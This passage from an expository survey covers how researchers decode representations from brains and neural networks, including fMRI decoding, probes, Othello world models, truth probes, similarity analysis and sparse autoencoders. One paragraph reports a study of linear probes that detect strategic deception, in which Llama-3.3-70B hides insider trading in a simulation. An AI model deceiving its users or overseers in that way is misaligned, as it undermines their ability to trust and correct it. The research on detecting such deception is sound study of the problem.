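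The researchers divided each person's scans into two halves. To tell chairs from shoes, they compared the chair pattern in one half with the chair and shoe patterns in the other. If the two chair patterns were more alike, the comparison counted as correct. They were correct in 96 per cent of comparisons, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Picking the right category out of all eight requires getting seven such comparisons right, so an average of 96 per cent in pairs corresponds to between 72 and 96 per cent for the harder task, depending on how the errors cluster.

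Accuracy hardly changed, at 94 per cent, when Haxby and colleagues left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Even within the small region that responded most to faces, they could identify the category from the pattern 83 per cent of the time, and only shoes were no better than chance. A region's weak responses therefore carry information as well as its strong ones, as one would expect of a distributed code. These results don't show whether the rest of the brain uses the face region's information about other categories, such as bottles.

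In data from an earlier experiment with faces, houses and chairs, patterns for photographs could also be used to identify line drawings, and vice versa, in 96 per cent of comparisons. The patterns therefore did not merely reflect the brightness or texture of the photographs. But a drawing of a chair has the outline of a chair, so this result does not show whether the patterns represent the concept of a chair or only its shape.

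### Predicting activity for new words

A decoder trained on eight categories can only ever answer with one of the eight. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, got round this by working in the opposite direction, from meaning to activity. They described each noun by how often it occurs near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "hear", in a trillion words of text. "Celery", for example, has a value of 0.84 for "eat". Their model predicts the activity of a voxel *v* for a word *w* as

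y_v = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

where f_1(w) to f_25(w) are the word's values for the verbs and the numbers c are weights learned from scans. A word that nobody has seen in the scanner still has values for the verbs, so the model can predict a brain image for it.

Nine participants viewed 60 nouns, each with a picture. For each participant, the researchers trained the model on 58 nouns, predicted brain images for the other two, and chose the better-fitting way to pair the two predictions with the two real images. Guessing would again be correct 50 per cent of the time. The model's pairings were correct 77 per cent of the time on average, with scores for individual participants ranging from 68 to 85 per cent.

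The figure fell in harder versions of the test, to 70 per cent when the training set contained nothing from the categories of the two test words, and to 62 per cent when both words came from the same category, like celery and corn. The researchers also had the model pick the right word from 1,001 candidates. On average, it ranked the right word above 72 per cent of them, at about number 280.

A description can work to some extent even if the brain does not use it. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the verbs with 115 sets of 25 randomly chosen words, the sets averaged 60 per cent. The best set reached only 68 per cent, which favours the view that the brain represents celery partly in terms of eating but does not establish it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the activity represented numbers in binary and the experimenter described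 them in decimal. Decoding still succeeded, because binary and decimal translate regularly into each other.

### From brain scans to sentences

In one of the strongest recent results, *Mind Captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) replaces the 25 verbs with the internal activity of a language model. Horikawa trained linear decoders to take fMRI scans of a person watching a video and predict the activity a language model would have when reading a caption of that video. A second stage searches for a text that would produce the predicted activity. According to NTT (2025), the Japanese company behind the work, the program improves candidate texts step by step. The output sentence does not have to come from a prepared list.

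Six people watched 2,196 short videos and later recalled some of them. According to Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*, text generated from their fMRI signals while they watched matched the right caption in a set of candidates about half the time. For recalled videos, accuracy for the best participants was close to 40 per cent with 100 candidates, where guessing would give 1 per cent. The recall result is more striking because no video was on screen to drive the activity.

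The sentences distinguish who does what to whom, as in a dog chasing a man. But the scans may not have contained this distinction, because a language model can put "dog", "man" and "chase" in a plausible order based on which sentences are likely. Horikawa acknowledges that biases in the model and data could influence the results, and that further tests are needed to establish whether the brain represents such compositional information. A good test would use pairs of videos with the roles reversed.

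### Information that the brain may not use

The cells that carry signals out of the eye contain all the visual information the brain receives. A powerful enough decoder could therefore detect dogs from the activity of these cells, though hardly anyone would say that the eye represents dogs. Neuroscientists usually use linear decoders to avoid mistaking decodable information for representation, because a neuron that receives the cells' signals could extract anything that a linear decoder can.

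Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that this precaution fails. They call its conclusion the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They reply that a linear decoder will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain does not use or that arise from how the scanner samples the tissue.

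Their best example comes from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Cells there respond to the tilt of lines, and decoders can tell from fMRI which of two tilts a person is seeing. But cells that prefer the same tilt sit in columns too fine for a voxel to resolve, so we don't know why the decoding works. Perhaps some voxels contain slightly more columns of one kind, or perhaps the decoder picks up on an unevenness in the area's map of the visual field, or on the edges of the striped patches that participants look at. We know that the area represents tilt from recordings of single cells, not from the decoding.

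In other cases the dictum gives the wrong answer. The brain area V5 is specialised for motion, yet in one set of scans a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65 per cent from V5. A decoder can also miss information that cells carry. In monkeys, single cells in certain areas distinguish one face from another, but a decoder applied to fMRI scans of the same areas could not.

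One test is whether the decoded information goes with behaviour. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher asked people to tell shapes apart. The researchers could decode the shapes from early visual areas and from a later one, the lateral occipital cortex, but only in the later area was decoding better when the person answered correctly. This suggests that the task depended on the later area's patterns. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence useful but not sufficient, because activity in an early area can predict behaviour without being in a form that guides it, and later areas may first have to transform it. That seems right for the claim that an area represents shape, although it would be odd to deny that the brain uses the early area's information at all. An experiment that changes the activity is needed to settle the matter.

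### Testing a probe with random labels

Researchers can at least measure how much of a result comes from the decoder. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word is. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

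| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear with 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear with 10 units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large nonlinear probe also reaches 92.8 per cent on random labels, so its 97.3 per cent on the real ones is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned. In the comparison between layers (last row), parts of speech can be decoded slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but the second layer is more selective. The first layer's small lead may arise only because individual words are easier to recognise from it.

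Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. It would have ranked last on selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity makes a probe's accuracy weak evidence that the network contains the information, but doesn't show that the information is missing. Even when selectivity is high, the network may not use the information.

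The general method is still used, with controls designed for whatever shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

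### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "yours"

Results like ELMo's favour linear probes, but a linear probe can also fail because the researcher is testing for the wrong concept. The best-known example is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. When a player encloses a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they turn the enclosed discs over.

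In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input contained only the names of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To test whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

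Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, hardly better than the roughly 27 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They were still wrong about roughly a quarter of squares on the untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained one did not come simply from computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

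In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for that square and move number | black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
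| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when *m* times *t* is 1, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bt*, and compare it with a cut-off. The two cases in which the disc is black score *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, and the two in which it is white score *a* − *b* and −*a* + *b*. Both pairs average zero, so no cut-off can have both black cases above it and both white cases below. A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* by *t*, and in effect it was converting the network's mine-or-yours coding into the researchers' black-or-white labels.

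Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description of the board into the other, so the two contain the same information. They differ in which one later units can read in a single step. Evidence that doesn't depend on probes also supports the "mine" and "yours" description. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network's attention mechanism that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are one's own.

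So when a linear probe fails, the researcher may be using the wrong description of something the network does represent. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a unit whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. Gravity depends on the square of the distance, so calling this a linear representation of squared distance is at least as natural as calling it a nonlinear representation of distance.

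The drawback of this freedom is that somebody who tries enough vocabularies will eventually find one that fits, and more than one may fit well. Linear probes can also read off which discs the latest move turned over. The better score favours "mine" over "black", and so do the task and the network's attention.

A near-perfect probe score also doesn't mean that the network relies only on the board to find legal moves. With the new labels, probes already reach about 91 per cent accuracy after the network's first layer, so most squares take little working out. From about the middle of the game, the network often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get the whole board right. It seems to have a second way of finding them, perhaps because nearly every empty square is a legal move late in the game. Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's internal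 representation of the board and found that its moves changed to match, which a probe alone could not have shown.

### True and false sentences

"E6 is mine" is a statement that can be true or false, and researchers have tried to train probes that detect whether statements in general are true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, the leader of the study of nouns, gave language models true and false sentences about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics. They reported that probes could tell the true sentences from the false ones with an average accuracy of 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model.

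Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to decode truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction in the network's activity that gave the two statements confident probabilities adding up to 1. A direction that tracks truth should do this, because exactly one of the two statements is true.

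Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes on ordinary sentences, then applied them to sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to about chance, and below chance in some tests. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not beyond them. The method without labels has another weakness, because other properties, such as being what most people would say, also belong to exactly one of a statement and its negation.

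Negation could cause such a failure if a probe detected whether the things a sentence mentions go together, rather than whether the sentence is true. Paris goes with "capital of France", so the probe would label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. It would score 100 per cent on ordinary sentences and 0 on negated ones. A direction that mixed this property with truth would score somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent on negated sentences.

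As in the Othello case, the two properties are related by multiplication. If true is 1 and false is −1, going together equals truth multiplied by the form of the sentence, which is 1 for ordinary sentences and −1 for negated ones. The two properties always match on ordinary sentences, so those sentences alone can't distinguish them. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found one direction in several language models that follows truth in both forms, and another whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence is negated. After training on both forms, their probe reached about 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. This largely answers the objection about "not", but other kinds of sentences might still show that the probe tracks some other property that only coincides with truth on the sentences tested.

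### What would count as a belief

A probe that separates true from false sentences has found something about the sentences. Calling it the model's belief is a further claim, and Herrmann and Levinstein set out what it requires in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They proposed four criteria, each of which a model can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The reading is mostly right about things we have good reason to think the model knows.
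- **Coherence.** The readings fit together logically. A probe that gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.8 to its negation fails.
- **Uniformity.** The same direction works across subjects, so that the researcher does not need one probe for cities and another for chemistry.
- **Use.** What the model does depends on the representation.

Accuracy is an awkward requirement because beliefs can be false. If a probe labels a common misconception "true", either the model believes the misconception or the probe is faulty. The other criteria help distinguish these cases. A false belief is the better explanation if the model's answers to related questions fit the misconception and altering the representation changes those answers. Coherence can't be an absolute requirement either, since people with inconsistent beliefs still have beliefs.

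These criteria also matter for lie detection. A liar says something they believe is false, so a model can lie only if it has beliefs. Williams and colleagues list it as an open question whether leading models have the mental states that lying requires.

### From single beliefs to a log of thoughts

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the aim from concepts to propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that a bridge is open or wanting it to be open. Most work on artificial networks looks for concepts, such as "dog" or "bridge", but Chalmers argues that we also need a system's attitudes to explain and predict what it does. His central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI system's relevant attitudes as they change over time.

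Current methods fall short of this in different ways. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A truth probe can indicate whether a model treats a sentence it is reading as true, but it cannot list what else the model believes. Methods that find concepts automatically do not need a target chosen in advance, but a list containing "bridge" and "open" does not show that the model represents the bridge as open. A log must also record the model's attitude correctly, since a model that represents an open bridge might believe the bridge is open, be planning for it to be open, or be writing a story about it.

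In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad included statements that a model could not know to be true or false, such as those about invented things. A probe with only two labels has to label such statements true or false, so it cannot distinguish disbelief from having no opinion. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal, distinct from both truth and falsehood, and the signals for truth and falsehood were not always mirror images. These results fit belief better than a single scale from false to true does, because people have no opinion on most things.

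In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct when it was instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probe in more realistic situations, such as a simulation in which the model hides insider trading. With the cut-off set so that 1 per cent of ordinary replies caused a false alarm, the probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive replies. The probe detected deception impressively well, but this is weaker evidence about what the model believed. The probe may have found a direction for behaving dishonestly, and it does not show which statement the model took to be true.

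The Othello probes are still the closest thing to a thought log. Together they give a statement about every square after every move, and researchers can check each one against the real board. This was possible only because all the statements could be listed in advance from the game itself, and even then the first attempt described the squares in the wrong terms.

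## Comparing the similarity structure of different networks

A probe trained on one network is useless on another, because its weights apply only to the first network's units. Retraining the Othello network from different random starting weights would almost certainly change the direction for "mine", and the old probe would miss it. Brains pose the same problem. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) points out that every neuron in one person's brain cannot be paired with a neuron in another's, since people do not even have equal numbers of neurons. Two people can still both think of a dog, and if each does so by means of an activity pattern, the question is what the two patterns have in common.

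### A position among other positions

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is defined by its position relative to other concepts, a view called state-space semantics. In a space with one axis for each unit's activity, the patterns for dogs fall in a region close to the one for wolves and far from the one for teapots. On this view, these relations make the region the concept "dog", and two people share the concept to the extent that their regions have the same relations to other regions.

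Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can match only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes have the same meanings. For example, a position that is high on nose width in one person's space has no counterpart in a space whose axes stand for other things. So we would need to know which axes match in meaning before comparing any concepts, but the theory was meant to explain sameness of meaning in the first place.

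Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered by ignoring the axes. They gave two networks the same stimuli, measured the distance between every pair of patterns within each network, and then correlated the two lists of distances. Here is a small case with three stimuli:

| | Network A (two units) | Network B (three units) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for dog | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
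| Pattern for cat | (1, 4) | (3, 6, 8) |
| Pattern for car | (5, 4) | (11, 10, 0) |
| Distance from dog to cat | 3 | 9 |
| Distance from cat to car | 4 | 12 |
| Distance from dog to car | 5 | 15 |

We can't correlate the patterns directly because they have different lengths. But every distance in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, so the distances have a correlation of 1. Suppose a third network has distances of 4, 3 and 5 in the same order. It puts the cat nearer to the car than to the dog, yet its distances still have a correlation of 0.5 with A's. With so few items, distances can correlate moderately even when the networks' similarity structures differ seriously.

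### Colour networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of each sample's light at a range of wavelengths. To imitate species with different sense organs, they coded the samples in four ways: as decimals, as binary digits, as bumps of activity spread over several units, and as only a serial number.

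Networks that received the same code but started from different random weights developed distances that correlated above 0.87. Correlations across the decimal, bump and binary codes were still above 0.8, but these codes were already alike before any training. The decimal and bump codes correlated almost perfectly with each other, and the binary code correlated at about 0.6 with both. Only the serial numbers were different enough to resemble input from another sense, and networks that used them matched the others less well.

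A second experiment varied the number of units in the middle layer from one to ten. Networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, those with the same input code but different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 with each other. Their middle layers correlated only weakly with the inputs, at 0.23 for the decimals and 0.33 for the serial numbers, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. But the correlation between the decimal networks and the serial-number networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

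Their method therefore works as intended, and their networks show that the number of units hardly matters. The evidence that creatures with different senses arrive at the same structure is much weaker. All the networks also learned the same five colour names, which leads any network that succeeds at the task to represent samples with the same name more similarly.

### Neural space and semantic space

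Churchland took this as a decisive answer to his critics. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that it answered a different question. The axes in their argument stood for properties such as hardness or nose width, while the axes in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are units. Even a perfect way to match states across brains of different sizes would not by itself show that matching states have the same content.

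They also described two people who agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, although one of them believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match exactly on the three dimensions they share, yet it would be odd to call the concepts the same. This counts against Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can sit inside a larger one. It is less of a problem for the correlation of distances, because the pattern for "rock" should lie unusually close to the pattern for "turtle" in the person who holds the belief about turtles. But an experimenter would notice this difference only by including turtles, so a match always depends on which items were compared.

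A related objection is that people come to their concepts with different histories and beliefs. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot be used to answer it. That seems right, because the colour networks all saw samples from the same set and learned the same names for them.

Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content would be much use even if someone could measure it. A landscape with a tiger may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but an animal's survival depends on the difference. A correlation of 0.93 between two networks leaves some mismatch, and we can't tell from the correlation whether that mismatch involves something as important as the tiger or as minor as the grass.

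### Matching without labels

Laakso and Cottrell knew which patterns to pair because they knew which colour had caused each one. Critics thought this was cheating, because the theory was meant to explain meaning by internal relations alone. Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, argued that the patterns can be paired without this knowledge. In the example above, the three patterns form a triangle in each network, and "cat" is the corner opposite the longest side in both, so someone who had never heard of cats could pair the two corners. With more concepts, the procedure is to rotate one shape, or its mirror image, until its corners match the other's. Unless the shape is symmetrical, there is only one perfect fit, and Churchland thought symmetry very unlikely in a network of any substantial size.

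Real networks never fit perfectly, so Churchland scored how well they fit. He divided the difference between each pair of matching sides by their sum, averaged the results and subtracted the average from 1. For networks A and B, every pair of sides gives the same fraction, such as 6/12, so the score is 0.5. Churchland suggested that two conceptual frameworks are nearly untranslatable if no mapping between them scores better than about one-half, yet these triangles have exactly the same shape. Anyone who uses his score therefore has to bring the two spaces to the same scale first, which a correlation does automatically.

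In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) describe a program that pairs the concepts of two systems, and show that the similarities within each system can be enough to do this. The program worked much better when it combined these similarities with outside information, such as labels, than when it used either alone. The paper concludes that the two accounts of meaning, one based on relations between concepts and the other on outside information, support each other.

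### Monkeys and people

Neuroscientists adopted the comparison of distances under the name representational similarity analysis. *Representational similarity analysis (2008)* presented it as a way to relate models to brain recordings without deciding which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron or voxel. The method uses a table showing how dissimilar the activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli. Two such tables can be correlated even if one comes from electrodes and the other from a scanner.

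Kriegeskorte and colleagues used this method to compare monkeys with people. They showed the same 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals, plants and objects to two monkeys and four people. They had recordings of 674 single neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, and they scanned the same region in the people, using the 316 voxels that responded most to pictures. They measured the dissimilarity of two patterns as 1 minus their correlation, which gave 4,186 dissimilarities for each species.

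The two tables correlated at 0.49, far more than when the researchers shuffled the pictures' labels. In both species, the patterns formed one cluster for animate things and another for inanimate things, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies, although the analysis used no information about these categories. Some finer detail also matched, with correlations of 0.51 among the animate things alone and 0.20 among the inanimate ones. The correlation among human faces was −0.05, perhaps because there were only twelve of them, or because monkeys and people tell human faces apart in different ways.

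The clusters are better evidence of shared categories than the overall correlation of 0.49 between the species, because resemblances of shape alone can produce a fairly high correlation. Within the human brains, the table for the inferior temporal cortex correlated at 0.38 with the table for early visual areas, which had no such clusters. None of the simple image models tested, such as ones based on colour or outline, reproduced the clusters. The species agreed least on an aubergine and the back of a head, the only two pictures that the human participants had described as ambiguous. This small detail also suggests that more than appearance was involved.

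Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating patterns from brain scans can create similarities that are not in the brain. This artifact is unlikely to explain the match between the species, because the monkey data came from electrodes. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair misses the overall shape of a space, and they use methods from topology to capture it.

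### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the much bolder claim that as artificial networks grow and improve, their activity patterns become more alike, whatever their design and even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

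*Brain-Language Model Alignment (2025)* describes the test as a measure of whether two models place similar items close together. For a photograph of a dog and its caption, the test finds the ten photographs whose patterns in an image model are nearest to the dog's, and the ten captions whose patterns in a language model are nearest to the caption's. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher against image models, but the best scores were about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. With about a thousand items, chance would give 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete.

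In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues came close to carrying out Churchland's matching without labels. An embedding is the vector that a language model produces for a whole text. They trained a translator to convert one model's embeddings into another's, without having both models' embeddings for any text. The translator had to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the other model's real embeddings, recover the original vector when translating back, and preserve the relations between texts. For some pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. This is hard to explain unless the models share much of their structure. However, the two sets of texts were of the same kind, so the experiment does not show that models with very different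 experience could be matched.

Later tests have narrowed the claim of convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that many similarity scores rise for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Larger models can score higher by chance, and so can any two models if researchers compare all their layers and report only the best match. The study corrected for this by shuffling the items, recalculating the scores and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled results. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the upward trend with model size largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for shared neighbours. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items are close to one another, but not on how close they are. Churchland's account requires agreement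 on distances too, because he defines a concept by its distances from all the others.

Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how researchers test it. *Back into Plato's Cave* reported that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapses when the test set is much larger, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the collapse to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The ten photographs nearest to a spaniel may be other dogs in a set of a thousand, but all spaniels on lawns in a set of millions. Two models that agree perfectly about dogs can easily disagree about which of those spaniel photographs are most similar.

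*Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612 on a scale from 0 to 1. Untrained versions of the models, with random weights, scored 0.864, so the 0.612 is not good evidence of convergence. The paper concludes that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and the shared statistics of their data. The scores support the first conclusion for this measure but not the second, because training may have destroyed one kind of similarity and built up another, and a single score cannot distinguish the two.

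### Same distances, different contents

Shared data could explain much of the agreement between trained models. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and people wrote the captions that link text to pictures. So two models might agree because both have learned how people describe the world, including descriptions that are wrong.

Networks can also produce the same distances by different means. Suppose that every animal in a set of pictures has fur and legs, and every vehicle has neither. A network that detects only fur and a network that detects only legs will both put the animals in one place and the vehicles in another, so their distances will correlate perfectly. The two networks would respond differently to a picture of a hairless dog or a fur hat. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar scores could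 explain why comparisons between artificial networks and the primate visual system have produced contradictory results.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that two networks differ when they compute the same thing. If we multiply the second unit's activity in network A by ten, the distances become 30, 4 and 30.3, and their correlation with the original distances falls from 1 to about 0.01. But if we also divide a later unit's weight on that activity by ten, the later unit computes exactly what it did before, so the network's behaviour need not change.

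A match also doesn't identify the concepts. The triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 could describe three towns or three smells just as well as a dog, a cat and a car. This is Newman's objection to structure again. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* makes a similar point about the convergence hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structures are not enough to fix what models represent, and that researchers should also examine the tasks for which models use them. If somebody already has a good reading of one network, a match can help carry it over to another, but any ambiguity carries over too. Even if two frogs had exactly the same distances between all their patterns, it would still be unclear whether the pattern that makes them snap means "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

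## Searching for concepts without choosing them beforehand

A probe detects only the concept researchers trained it to detect, and a comparison of distances covers only the items they chose to present. Both methods can miss a concept that nobody thought of, as the first probes of the Othello network missed "mine" and "yours". A language model may use far more concepts than anyone could guess one at a time. A list of the network's concepts, compiled from its activity alone, would help, and people could then name the concepts on it.

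### One equation for every pattern

To compile such a list, researchers have to assume something about how concepts make up a pattern. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write as

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is an input, such as a sentence, and f(x) is the activity pattern it produces, a list of d numbers. The table A has d rows and M columns, and each column is the direction of one concept. The list z(x) gives each concept a strength of zero or more. Multiplying A by z(x) scales each direction by its concept's strength and adds the results.

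In the earlier example with two units and three concepts, the directions were (1, 0) for "dog", (−0.5, 0.87) for "car" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "cloud". A dog at strength 1 and a car at 0.4 give z(x) = (1, 0.4, 0), and the pattern is (0.8, 0.35).

A researcher sees only the patterns and has to work out both A and z(x). Even if A were known, the strengths (1.3, 0.7, 0.3) would produce the same pattern, (0.8, 0.35), as (1, 0.4, 0), because equal amounts of all three concepts cancel out. The hypothesis therefore includes the assumption that z(x) is sparse, meaning that at most K of its M entries differ from zero. For instance, a headline about a Wimbledon final involves tennis, England and the names of two players, but not the many thousands of other concepts a network may represent. In the three-concept example, a limit of two active concepts rules out (1.3, 0.7, 0.3) and leaves (1, 0.4, 0) as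 the only answer.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept has a direction, from a weak version, that only some do. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one.

Sparse codes are older than language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke photographs down into sums of a few learned elements, and these elements resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

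### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns A and z(x) together. Researchers first run the network they want to study on a large amount of text and save the pattern that one layer produces for each token. The autoencoder then processes each saved pattern in three steps:

1. **Encoding.** For each feature on its list, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the pattern's numbers, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the feature's strength. The list, called a dictionary, is often 16 to 64 times as long as the pattern.
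2. **Limiting.** Some designs charge a penalty for the total strength of all features. Others, such as TopK, keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero.
3. **Reconstruction.** The autoencoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the squared difference between this sum and the original pattern as small as possible.

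With a penalty, training minimises the squared difference plus λ times the sum of the strengths, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of features. Suppose a pattern is exactly the direction for "dog" at strength 1, and the autoencoder gives that feature the strength s. Training then minimises (1 − s)² + λs. If λ is 0.2, the minimum is at s = 0.9, which is 10 per cent too low. TopK designs avoid this because they limit the number of active features rather than their strength.

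These steps use no words, so the resulting features are just numbered directions. Researchers name each feature the same way they name a single unit, by describing the texts that activate it most and checking that description against new texts.

Two studies at Anthropic made the method popular. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied it to a small language model. They found features for such things as DNA sequences and legal terms, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, recount. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial model. The best known of these was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and features with similar directions stood for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Many researchers took such features to be the concepts that superposition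 had hidden. (If Cammarata is right that a network's own units suffice, nobody needs a second network to find them.)

### Testing the method on known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so an autoencoder's list can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial patterns from features they had chosen. For the features, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and they added up about twenty of them to make each pattern. As in real networks, some features were far more common than others, with the most common active in about 6 per cent of patterns and the rarest in about three in a million. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

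All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, where 100 per cent is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average pattern. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

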